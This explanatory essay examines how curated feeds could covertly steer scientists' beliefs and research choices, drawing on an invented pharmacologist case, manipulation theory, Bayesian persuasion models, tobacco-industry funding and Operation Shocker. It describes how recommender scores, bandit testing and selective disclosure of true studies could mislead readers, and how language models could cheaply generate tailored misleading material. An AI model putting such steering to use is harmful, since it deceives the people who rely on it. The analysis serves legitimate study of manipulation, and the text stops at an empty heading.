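# Steering scientists with AI-curated information: the concern, the evidence and how it could be detected

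## The concern and how selected evidence can mislead

Scientists read only a small part of what their field publishes, and software chooses a growing share of what they read. A *recommender system* is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what the user will click, read or value. The resulting ordered list is a *feed*, whether it contains social media posts, new papers, search results or an AI assistant's summary. *Curation* means choosing which items appear in a feed and in what order, without altering the items.

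The concern is that whoever controls the curation could use it to *steer* a researcher, meaning to move the researcher's beliefs or choice of research question towards a target someone else has set. Nothing in the feed would have to be false. The researcher would read genuine papers, judge them by ordinary standards, and end up with the belief or question the curator wanted, thinking they had arrived at it independently. Philosophers who study manipulation and economists who study persuasion have worked on parts of this problem, but mostly about voters, shoppers and judges rather than scientists.

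### A steered researcher

Lena Brandt, an invented pharmacologist, has money for one more project. She is choosing between a larger trial of a nerve pain drug that early work suggests is effective and a programme on a rival compound. A literature service emails her new papers every Monday, an AI search tool answers her questions with a ranked list and a short summary, and a social media feed shows her what colleagues are talking about. Suppose that the firm behind the rival compound wants her to drop the drug, and that its ownership stakes and advertising contracts give it a say in how all three services rank their items.

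The firm can steer Brandt using only real evidence. Several small trials of the drug have failed by chance, as small trials sometimes do, and the Monday email lists these first. The search tool also returns them first and puts the successful trials on the third page. Her social feed shows posts from respected colleagues who have switched to the rival compound, but few from those who have not. Brandt checks the methods of the failed trials and finds no problems, because the methods are sound. After two months she writes a grant application for the rival compound, believing that she has looked into the drug and made up her own mind.

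The firm could also have steered her without changing her opinion of the drug. If it had filled her feed with interesting open problems about the rival compound, she might have chosen the same project without forming any false beliefs. This kind of steering is harder to object to and harder to correct, since she would have no mistaken belief for a later trial to disprove.

The same feed could arise without anyone intending it. Brandt clicks on one failed trial in January, the software predicts that she will click on others, and by March her feed shows little but failed trials. This is *side-effect influence*, a change in beliefs or choices that a system causes but whose direction nobody chose. Brandt could not tell from her screen whether this or steering had produced the feed.

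### Who has put the concern forward

Kokotajlo (2020) gave an early statement of the concern in *Persuasion Tools*, a post he marked as speculation on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. He listed six kinds of persuasion tool, from software that analyses audiences for political campaigns to chatbots and drugs that make people suggestible. The relevant kind here is what he called "feeders", the recommendation algorithms that control people's daily news and, through search engines, much of what they find when they search for themselves. He thought selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news. He also gave reasons to expect the tools to improve. Language models make it easy to measure something as vague as a person's ideology, so developers can train a system to change it, and a system with millions of users gets feedback far sooner than propagandists did in the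 radio age.

Kokotajlo was writing about people in general. A reader who commented on the essay applied it to anyone who tries to research a topic independently, and described a situation almost exactly like Brandt's. A search engine able to interpret its own results and predict the user's tastes could push the user toward one conclusion, and the user would hold it more firmly because they seemed to have reached it alone.

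He expected slow, gradual progress in persuasion tools, with defences improving alongside, so that societies would reason together somewhat worse but not dramatically so. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would matter more than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He thought it improbable that truth would gain if every side of a dispute had the same tools, because two decades of internet use had not had that effect. He offered no measurement for this, and a later reviewer of the essay complained that he had not explained his reasons.

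Three years later, in *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, the LessWrong author trevor made a much stronger claim, this time about researchers. A "clown attack" makes low-status people the visible advocates of an idea so that respectable people will avoid thinking about it. trevor was more than 70% confident that such attacks are common and that governments or intelligence agencies use them deliberately, and described AI safety researchers as badly exposed. In trevor's account, states depend on AI progress for information warfare and may come to see those researchers as an obstacle.

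In the post, trevor wrote that a platform could make an opinion look far more common than it is within a particular group, such as scientists. It could earn trust by showing what is truly popular 98% of the time, and use the other 2% to decide what becomes popular. Its operators could find methods that work by running a multi-armed bandit, a program that tries many options and shifts towards those that get results, on combinations of posts and millions of users. trevor acknowledged not having seen data of this kind, which only large technology companies and intelligence agencies hold.

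One commenter replied that basically nothing in the post was true. The commenter said that discrediting an idea by having a low-status person voice it is an old technique, and did not think it especially effective. The commenter also argued that human minds are much sturdier than software. A flaw in an operating system can give an attacker complete control, whereas the human equivalent is something like junk food, which might lead a person to eat 5% more calories. In the commenter's view, AI companies have put little effort into steering thought beyond keeping people on a website, and most real manipulation is mass advertising. A defender of the post answered that religions and political parties keep billions of followers with quite ordinary techniques, and that the worry was about intelligence agencies taking over the technology rather than about the companies.

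The commenter has the stronger case on the evidence. The examples trevor gives, including the early dismissal of the idea that Covid came from a laboratory, show at most that an idea can lose credibility through its associations, not that anybody arranged this. But the junk food comparison is weaker than the commenter supposed. A 5% push is trivial to someone with a settled opinion, but it could decide the matter for someone choosing between two projects she likes about equally. Nobody in the exchange had measured any effect on scientists or anyone else.

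### What steering would require

For the firm to succeed with Brandt, six things have to be true.

Condition 1: The curator controls a large enough share of what the researcher sees.

Condition 2: The curator has a chosen target, either a conclusion or a research question, and selects items because they lead there.

Condition 3: The curator knows enough about the researcher to tell which items will move her.

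Condition 4: The selection does change what she believes or what she decides to study.

Condition 5: The change persists through the months or years that separate reading a paper from finishing a project.

Condition 6: The selection goes unnoticed, by her and by the people around her.

Since all six conditions must hold, the whole scenario is less likely than any one of them, though they are not equally demanding. A curator who wants a whole field to neglect a subject hardly needs condition 3, because everyone can be sent the same ten papers. Condition 1 looks hard to meet in science, because Brandt also has conference talks, reference lists and a colleague down the corridor, none of which the firm ranks. Side-effect influence fails condition 2 by definition but may meet the other five. A curator also doesn't need AI. The tobacco industry funded research for decades before recommender systems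 existed, and it came close to meeting several of the conditions.

Recommender systems already provide the machinery for conditions 1 and 3. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines a recommender as an algorithm that takes a large set of items and determines which of them to display to a user. According to The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025), it draws on users' ratings, likes and searches, and on how long they watch, what they click on and what they ignore. The platform removes items that break its rules, and a fast, crude filter then cuts the rest down to a set of candidates. On YouTube, according to Google's outline of the process, this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower model then scores each candidate, and the user sees about ten of the highest-scoring items, sometimes after a final re-ordering.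 The score is the natural place to introduce an aim. *Recommender Systems 101* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) describes it as representing how much showing an item to a particular user in a particular context serves the platform's goals. What the score rewards depends on how the developers trained the system. To steer users, it might be enough to add a small bonus for papers that favour the target, because when hundreds of candidates compete for ten places, a small bonus decides many of them.

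### Whether a feed of true papers is manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and Brandt's case falls on one of the lines where they divide, since everything she reads is true.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) hold that manipulation is hidden influence, in which someone deliberately and secretly sways another person's decision by targeting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. An influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Manipulation therefore differs from rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons that a person can think about, and from coercion, which openly takes away every acceptable option but one. Deception is one form of manipulation, but other forms need no false statement, such as framing the facts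 to invite one interpretation or letting people know that others have already decided a certain way.

Brandt's feed plainly meets the requirements of intention and covertness, but it is less obvious that it exploits a vulnerability. Each paper gives her a reason that she is well able to evaluate, so each paper on its own is only rational persuasion. The hidden influence lies in the choice of papers, which exploits her habit of treating what she finds as a fair sample of what exists. If that habit counts as a vulnerability, the definition covers her case. It is a strange vulnerability, since nobody can read everything and every reader has to rely on some sample. Susser and colleagues' remarks on nudging, the practice of arranging choices so that people tend to choose a certain way, suggest that they would count it. They don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it informs openly,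 but they regard a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level as plausibly manipulative, because the arrangement works outside awareness and relies on a bias. A ranked page of search results is a similar arrangement.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden, since a guilt trip can be open and still manipulative. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine what her colleagues will think, and she sees through it. On the view that manipulation must be hidden, he did not manipulate her, so whether he manipulates anyone depends on how alert the customer is. Klenk thinks this misdescribes what the salesman did. He also thinks it has bad consequences, since it suggests that victims share the blame for failing to notice and that governments should educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Defenders of the view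 could avoid most of these objections by saying that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, but Klenk points out that Susser and colleagues reject that reading.

In his own definition an agent M aims to manipulate a person S if and only if

a) M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and

b) M disregards whether the method reveals to S whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

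Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls this indifference rather than carelessness, because successful manipulators are often very careful. The later version also no longer requires a human intention. The influence only needs to have a function, as YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching. In an example Klenk takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she expects sound arguments to win is still manipulating them.

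By Klenk's definition, Brandt's firm manipulates her, because it shows her real trials only because they persuade pharmacologists and would show her something else if that worked better. Whether the papers are true doesn't affect this verdict, which is a strength of Klenk's account here. But the account also gives some odd results. If the person who ranks her papers sincerely believes that the drug is useless and puts the failed trials first to show her why, he does not manipulate her, because he is not indifferent to her reasons, although she ends up just as wrong. An ordinary recommender that maximises clicks does manipulate her, even though its operators have no opinion about the drug. Klenk accepts that his definition covers many everyday dealings between buyers and sellers, but he replies that manipulation need not be wrong.

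In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four features that could be used to define manipulation and explain the difficulties with each, but they don't propose a single definition. They focus on AI systems that manipulate without their designers intending it. A firm that manipulates deliberately is therefore outside their main subject, but the same difficulties apply. They are clear that true statements can manipulate. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend from flying can tell him about real, recent plane crashes.

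A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It may never act on that incentive, and it may do harm by accident without one. A system has *intent*, in their sense, if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that left it out would include accidents. Brandt's firm has both in the everyday sense, but the software that ranks her papers might have neither if an engineer had merely typed in a list of trials to promote.

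*Covertness* is a matter of degree, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can say in general what a person must be unaware of for influence to be covert. It could be the existence of the system, how its makers trained it, or how it reaches its decisions. Brandt knows that an algorithm sorts her Monday email, but not what it sorts for. Most users of search engines and academic alerts are probably in the same position, so nearly all of these tools would count as covert under a loose definition, while the firm would not be acting covertly under a strict one.

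*Harm* has to be measured against a baseline, because people's beliefs change anyway and many of the changes are good. One proposal compares the change with the shift that would have happened without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues point out that "without" could mean items in random order, the newest first, a competitor's ranking, or no platform at all. The choice matters for Brandt, whose feed is badly skewed compared with a random sample of trials but may not look unusual next to a rival search tool that has skews of its own. Condemning all intentional influence would not remove the need for a baseline, because people want some of it. Pupils ask for programs that order mathematics exercises for them, for example, and those programs are meant to change what they believe.

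Klenk's criticism of covertness has had some effect, but the idea persists. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), by Franklin and colleagues, uses the same features and accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, except in cases such as guilt trips and other emotional pressure. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still describes AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see.

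Whichever definition we use, we can't tell from it whether Brandt has lost any independence. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it by experiment. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, leave open whether recommendations gradually reduce people's autonomy or are only the online form of word of mouth. They also warn against comparing users with an imaginary self free of outside influence.

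For scientific reading, the narrower term *epistemic manipulation* is more useful. It means influencing belief by hiding or bypassing the reasons a person would want to weigh. The successful trials on the third page are such reasons, since Brandt would certainly have wanted to weigh them. The firm would still be steering her if it merely tempted her with interesting problems elsewhere, but the term fits that case less well because the firm need not hide any reason from her.

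### Five genuine studies

*Selective disclosure* means showing only the true results that favour one conclusion. A small calculation shows roughly how far it can shift a careful reader's beliefs.

Suppose the drug helps 60% of patients, and the only rival hypothesis is that it helps 40%. Brandt begins 90% sure of the correct figure, which is odds of 9 to 1. Her feed then shows her five studies of ten patients each, all real and competently run. In each study, four patients improved and six did not.

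Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, requires her to multiply her odds, for each study, by the probability of its result if the drug helps 60%, divided by the probability of the same result if it helps 40%. For four improvements and six failures this is

(0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶) / (0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶) = (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4/9.

Each study therefore cuts her odds to a little under half.

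| Studies read | Odds that the drug helps 60% | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.79 to 1 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.35 to 1 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.16 to 1 | 13.5% |

After the third study, she thinks the wrong hypothesis is more likely than the right one. She has made no mistake in logic, and she has given each study the weight it would deserve if it had reached her regardless of its result. But whether a study reached her depended on its result, and she could not have learned this from the contents of the five papers.

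To do this, the firm needs enough studies to choose from. If the drug helps 60% of patients, a ten-patient study produces exactly four improvements about 11% of the time, so it takes about 45 studies, on average, to yield five such results. A curator who also accepts studies with three or fewer improvements needs only about 30, and those weaker results are more misleading. In a trial of a hundred patients, forty or fewer would improve only about 4 times in 100,000, so a curator would be unlikely to find such a trial. Selective disclosure should therefore work best in fields that run many small, noisy studies, and poorly where a few large trials settle the question.

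Suppose someone then tells Brandt that the five papers came from a pool of 45 studies, and that the other forty had some number of improvements other than four. If the drug helps 60% of patients, which is the truth, about 5 of the 45 studies should have exactly four improvements. If it helps 40%, about 11 should. The chance that a study has some other number is 0.889 if the drug helps 60% and 0.749 if it helps 40%. The five papers still multiply her odds in favour of 60% by (4/9)⁵, or about 0.017, but the other forty studies multiply them by (0.889/0.749)⁴⁰, or about 919. Together they multiply her odds by about 16. Her confidence in the truth should therefore rise from 90% to more than 99%, whereas the same five papers had lowered it to 13.5% before she knew about the pool.

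In an intermediate case that may be closer to real life, Brandt learns that somebody picked the papers for their bad results, but not how many papers there were to pick from. The five papers are then almost no evidence, since a large enough literature would contain five like them whichever hypothesis was true, and she should stay near 90%. Suspicion alone is enough to protect her from this trick, but she also loses whatever she might have learned from the papers.

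This example assumes an idealised reader with two hypotheses and no other information. A working pharmacologist would know something about how the drug acts and would probably wonder why every trial was so small. The 13.5% figure measures how strong selected evidence can be and does not come from an experiment on scientists.

### A reader who knows the selection rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that openness solves only part of the problem. One person can sway another who is perfectly rational and knows exactly how and why the first chose the information.

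"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor facing a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the just verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, while the prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge always acquits if he investigates nothing, and she convicts 30% of the time if his investigation reveals the whole truth.

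The prosecutor does best by choosing a test that flags every guilty defendant and also flags an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and the test flags them all. Of the 70 who are innocent, it flags 30 and clears 40. The judge knows all this, so when she sees a flag she works out that half of the flagged defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, knowing that only 30 are guilty.

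She is not misled on average. After a flag she puts guilt at 50%, after a clearance she puts it at zero, and

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3,

which is where she started. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit rational updating places on the prosecutor: he can produce any spread of beliefs he likes so long as their average equals the prior. He gains because her verdict is all or nothing. When the test clears someone her estimate of guilt drops from 30% to zero, and this costs him nothing, since she would have acquitted that defendant anyway. More generally, the sender can profit whenever the receiver would not do what he wants by default and small changes of belief would not alter what she does. If she adjusted her action in exact proportion to her belief, he would gain nothing.

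Choosing a research project is also close to all or nothing, since Brandt will run one trial or the other. Suppose she starts with a 10% estimate that the drug is the poor one, and will abandon it if that estimate reaches 50%. If she knows the firm's rule for selecting evidence, her later estimates must average 10%, so the firm can raise her to 50% at most one time in five. When the drug works, she would abandon it up to one time in nine. If the firm conceals the rule and has 45 small studies to choose from, it could get her to abandon the drug nearly every time.

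Kamenica and Gentzkow's model assumes that the sender cannot hide or distort a result once it is in, but the firm's method consists entirely of hiding results. The model fits better where a company commissions new trials and has to report all of them, or where a platform publishes its ranking rule and keeps to it. Economists have since relaxed other assumptions. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), for example, the prosecutor does not know the prior probability of guilt, though the judge does. In *bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion, an economist suggested using the model to think about persuasive AI. The discussion also includes a doubt that anyone could list every possible state of the world in most practical cases, as the mathematics requires. One can list the states when the question is whether a drug helps 60% or 40% of patients, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so for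 the question of what Brandt should study next.

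## Steering scientists before AI: tobacco research and Operation Shocker

Companies and governments tried to direct research, and the public's view of it, long before software ranked what people read. For more than forty years, American tobacco companies paid for and publicised research that suggested causes of disease other than cigarettes. US intelligence gave the Soviet Union documents about nerve agents for more than twenty years, hoping that Soviet chemists would waste their time on them. The tobacco campaign mostly targeted doctors, smokers and politicians, while the nerve agent operation targeted scientists.

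### The tobacco industry's research council

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's largest-circulation magazine, published "Cancer by the Carton". The next year doctors at Sloan-Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, found that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. The heads of six tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, convinced them that they would do better to support science than to shun it. In January 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, and soon hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it.

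The council began by running a two-page advertisement in 448 newspapers that promised impartial research into smoking and health. In April 1954 it sent 176,800 doctors a booklet quoting 36 scientists who questioned the link between smoking and disease, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The newspaper advertisement relied on authorities' doubts about the link, but left out that some of these authorities had also said it might exist and needed more study.

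Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* lists six areas of research, none of which is smoking: heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. Little testified in 1960 that the council had done no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. He also refused to fund animal experiments, which he thought relevant only to animals, and the council funded no epidemiology, the study of disease across populations. The case against cigarettes rested largely on experiments in which mice were painted with tobacco tar and on statistics about smokers, so the council was avoiding the studies most likely to strengthen that case.

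Much of the research the council did fund was good science. One beneficiary was Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding was important, and it also gave the tobacco companies another cause of lung cancer to talk about. *When Researchers Accept Funding from the Tobacco Industry* records that the council later boasted of having supported the immunologist Baruj Benacerraf, whose work won a Nobel prize.

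Lawsuits later made public many of the companies' internal documents, which leave little doubt about the companies' intent. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1970 the research director of Philip Morris wrote that the industry was interested in evidence it believed would refute the charge that cigarettes cause disease. Two years later Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's lobby group, wrote that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had been to create doubt about the charge without actually denying it. He wanted to give the public two alternative explanations: that smokers differ from other people to begin with, and that many factors contribute to the diseases blamed on smoking.

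An industry lawyer later said that many officials in 1953 had sincerely expected the claims about cancer to prove false, which may be true. But by 1970 the companies were choosing evidence based on the conclusion it supported, which is close to what Klenk means by manipulation.

The campaign seems to have had little effect on what its grantees believed. In a 1989 survey of council-funded scientists, the vast majority said smoking caused a wide range of serious and often fatal diseases. Only one in six said their research had anything to do with smoking and health. The money may have drawn good scientists away from the subject, or it may have gone to people who would never have worked on it. An immunologist such as Benacerraf would presumably have kept studying immunology whoever funded him, but the survey doesn't show how many of the others were like him.

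The public was slow to accept the link. In January 1954, 41% of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by 1999 the figure was 92%. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who used the industry's documents to reconstruct its campaign, argue that the campaign caused much of the delay in public opinion and regulation. But change might have been slow anyway, because smoking was a deeply ingrained habit, even among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave generously to politicians.

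### A model of the tobacco strategy

Nobody can rerun the 1950s without the council. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, instead simulated a scientific community that they could run with and without a propagandist. The basic version works like this:

1. Every scientist can use treatment A, which succeeds half the time, or treatment B, which is slightly better and succeeds, say, 55% of the time. The scientists know A's success rate. They know only that B is either that much better than A or that much worse.
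2. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence in B. In each round, those who favour B try it on a set number of patients. Those who favour A use A, and their results reveal nothing about B.
3. The scientists share their results with the colleagues they are linked to, and everyone updates by Bayes's theorem.
4. Policymakers run no trials. They start out sceptical of B, and each of them hears from a fixed number of scientists.
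5. The propagandist sees every trial and sends all the policymakers the ones in which B did worse than A would be expected to do. The policymakers treat these like any other evidence, even when they have already heard about the same trial from the scientist who ran it.
6. The run ends when all the scientists are more than 99% sure of B, or when all of them have given up on it.

Weatherall and colleagues looked at the runs in which the scientists got the right answer. Without a propagandist, the policymakers ended up only slightly behind the scientists. With a propagandist, under many settings, the policymakers became almost certain that treatment B was worse while the scientists became almost certain that it was better, even though nobody had invented or suppressed a result.

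As with Brandt's five papers, small studies give the propagandist the most misleading results to choose from. If B succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient trials will make it look worse than A, compared with about 13% of hundred-patient trials and less than 0.1% of thousand-patient trials. If twenty scientists each test B on ten patients, the propagandist has about five misleading trials per round to pass on. Because he picks trials that went badly for B, each one moves a policymaker in the wrong direction about three times as far as an average trial moves her in the right one. She would need to hear directly from sixteen of the twenty scientists just to keep her confidence steady. If each trial had a hundred patients, two scientists would be enough. These figures follow from the rules of the model, and the simulations show the same pattern.

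Part of the propagandist's power comes from repeating trials the policymaker has already heard about. If she could recognise them and counted each trial only once, nine scientists would be enough in the ten-patient case. In their own check, Weatherall and colleagues found that removing the double counting weakened the propagandist, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists.

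A larger scientific community is often no harder to misrepresent than a smaller one. When a field grows from twenty scientists to fifty, a policymaker who has time for five still hears from five, but the propagandist's supply of misleading ten-patient trials grows from about five per round to thirteen. If a field can test a hundred patients per round, policymakers also do better when two scientists test fifty each than when ten scientists test ten each.

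The propagandist can also run his own trials and publish only those that went badly for B. In this case, adding independent scientists always helps, because he isn't using their results. He does best by making his trials as small as possible. If he ran a thousand one-patient trials, he would have about 450 failures to report, whereas a single trial of a thousand patients would almost certainly favour B. But trials cost money, and readers may dismiss the results once they learn who paid. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selectively sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, particularly in large fields where scientists run small studies on difficult questions.

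They also replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist who reported one result for B and one against it in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random. Software that tried to balance the two sides of a scientific question could unintentionally cause the same delay.

In this model the propagandist never misleads the scientists, because he does not write to them. Real scientists are less protected. Brandt tests one or two hypotheses in her own laboratory and learns the rest of pharmacology from reading, so on most questions she is in the position of a policymaker. The simulated policymakers, however, are extremely trusting. They never ask why one correspondent sends them only failures, although that suspicion would protect them, as it would have protected Brandt. Weatherall and colleagues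 mention this defence but leave it for later work. They also accept that a model cannot prove what happened with tobacco, where the evidence that the strategy worked is still mainly historical.

### Funding researchers who already agree

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses a medical disaster to illustrate another option for a company with money to spend. An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, comes before most heart attacks, and in the late 1970s many cardiologists reasoned that drugs that suppressed arrhythmias would also prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group judged a drug by whether patients died.

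Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle, judged the drugs by whether they reduced arrhythmias. Measuring arrhythmias took days or weeks, whereas measuring survival took years and cost far more. Drug companies funded both men. When the companies held a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that counting deaths was unreasonably expensive. Researchers who disagreed were in the audience but were not on the programme.

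Winkle then noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers whose methods continued to favour the drugs kept their funding and published a great deal. They later wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. Arrhythmia suppression gradually became the standard measure, even among researchers who took no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

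In 1986 Morganroth recommended the same methods he had recommended in 1978, before he worked with the companies. He could truthfully have said that their money had not changed his mind. The companies found researchers whose honest methods already suited them and made those researchers more productive, a process Holman and Bruner call *industrial selection*. The field shifted because the favoured researchers produced more results and became more influential.

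To check that this could happen without any unconscious bias, Holman and Bruner built their own model. Twenty researchers compare a drug that works 45% of the time with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. Each has a fixed way of measuring success, and some of these methods make the drug look better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and their replacement copies the method of someone already in the field, most often someone who runs many trials. A company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method flatters the drug by more than a few percentage points. The grants have no direct effect on anyone's beliefs or methods, but even small ones made the field less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger ones reduced the chance further. If everyone measured success in the same way, the company had nobody to select and its money had no effect.

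Independent grants did not reliably solve the problem. A public funder that supported the most productive researchers made the bias worse, because the company's money had helped its favoured researchers become productive. The field did better if the funder ignored company-funded trials when it assessed applicants, though few funding agencies would find that easy to adopt.

Industrial selection may also explain why tobacco grantees so often denied having been influenced. Lee Wattenberg, a pathology professor at the University of Minnesota, received $176,920 from the council in the late 1970s and later sat on its advisory board. He told the Minnesota Daily, the university's student newspaper, that the industry had never influenced his research. He may well have been right, since the council could have chosen researchers whose work already suited it instead of trying to influence them.

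The heart-drug case is good evidence that companies favoured certain methods, but weaker evidence that this was decisive. Counting arrhythmias was quick and cheap, so the method would probably have spread to some extent without their help. In the model, fields with varied methods often reached the wrong answer even without a company. Favouring certain methods also did not stop the error from being corrected, since several industry-funded researchers had leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger, although the harm had lasted for years by then.

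The mechanism doesn't require the help to be money. A literature service that always listed Morganroth's papers first might have made newcomers more likely to copy him, which is one of the two effects of grants in the model, but it could not have funded his extra trials.

### Operation Shocker

Operation Shocker was an attempt to influence which problems scientists worked on. In 1959 the FBI put Joseph Cassidy, an Army sergeant with no training in espionage, in contact with a Soviet naval attaché in Washington. Cassidy posed as a traitor willing to sell secrets. He established his credibility by handing over genuine material from the American nerve agent programme, with the approval of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By 1964 he was able to start steering the Soviets towards a nerve agent that American researchers had studied and thought nobody could turn into a usable weapon. He gave them documents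 about it, some describing real work and others describing work that had never taken place. The aim was to sidetrack the Soviet chemical weapons programme, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Cassidy's Run*, the book by the journalist David Wise that brought the operation to public attention in 2000.

The best-known claim about Shocker is that it led Soviet chemists to develop a deadlier class of weapon, the nerve agents now called Novichok. On this account, the chemists pursued the research suggested by the false information and succeeded where the Americans had failed. If so, the Americans steered foreign scientists towards a research question but were wrong about what they would find.

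Wise is the main source of this claim, and his book implies it without stating it outright. Even Penguin Random House's description of *Cassidy's Run* (2000), which the publisher had reason to make dramatic, says only that the ploy "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, told a conference at Princeton that the operation "may have spurred" the Soviets to produce more lethal agents, but he was referring to Wise's book. The newsletter that reported his remark stated as fact that the deception had this effect, and Ramsay reprinted the newsletter's version in *Cold War Stories*.

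All of these accounts go back to one book, and its "may" was dropped as the claim was repeated. Counting Wise, the publisher, Garthoff and the newsletter as four independent sources would repeat the mistake of the policymakers who hear about one trial twice and count it as two.

The newsletter also seems to have confused Shocker with a different deception. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether US intelligence had been "a little too clever" in deceiving the Soviets. The FBI had used the double agent Dmitri Polyakov to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme after announcing its end. There is somewhat better evidence that this message matched what scientists came to believe. Well into the 1990s, almost all Soviet biological weapons scientists thought they were copying an American effort. But they might have believed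 this without Polyakov, since their own government had reasons to tell them so and probably few of them trusted American announcements.

The claim that Shocker led to Novichok could be true, but the evidence for it is weak. Stronger evidence would be a Soviet chemist's testimony or a planning document that connected the weapons work to Cassidy's papers, but Garthoff's reported remark and the newsletter provide neither. The Soviets were already interested in nerve agents, which is why they asked Cassidy about them, and their chemists could have found the new agents without his help. The evidence that the operation achieved its original aim of wasting Soviet effort is no better.

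Another important difference between Shocker and Brandt's case is that the Soviets believed they were reading stolen American secrets, so any chemist who used Cassidy's papers would have been following a foreign lead rather than making an independent discovery. Some of the papers were also false. The operation is good evidence that a government will try to misdirect scientists and can keep the attempt secret for two decades, but it is much weaker evidence about whether scientists follow the leads they are given.

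### What the campaigns cost

The tobacco council had a first-year budget of $1.2 million and the support of 23 Hill & Knowlton employees. By 1993 it had awarded more than $223 million in research grants, according to another article in the Los Angeles Times (1994). Tobacco Tactics puts the industry's disclosed spending at over $300 million across about forty years, or roughly $7.5 million a year. The companies gladly publicised the figure because they could argue that so much research would have found proof against cigarettes if there had been any. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports that the council lasted 44 years, until a 1998 legal settlement required it to dissolve.

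This was a small amount of money by the standards of American science. Fourteen researchers at the University of Minnesota received about $2.67 million from the council over four decades, while the university took in $312 million in research grants in 1997 alone. The council could not have controlled what most scientists worked on. It could reach many doctors with a booklet, but every doctor got the same one.

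Shocker needed fewer people than the tobacco campaign, but their work was more demanding. Cassidy kept up his pretence for 21 years, and two FBI agents died in a plane crash while watching a Soviet spy. Wise told the broadcaster C-SPAN that Cassidy passed 45,000 pages, all under FBI control. That is about forty pages a week, which somebody had to select or write and then clear for release. The Soviets covered part of the cost by paying Cassidy hundreds of thousands of dollars. The FBI also identified ten Soviet spies through the operation, so it had reasons to continue regardless of the effect on Soviet research.

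Language models could now do much of the routine work cheaply. A model can search the literature for trials that went badly, write a different booklet for each doctor, or draft forty plausible pages in a few minutes. An expert would still have to check that the pages could fool other experts. Trust would be harder to gain, except for the owner of a search tool that scientists already rely on. Cassidy spent about five years giving the Soviets genuine secrets before he could start to mislead them, and the council gained respectability by funding respectable science for decades.

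## Randomised trials of what scientists and judges read

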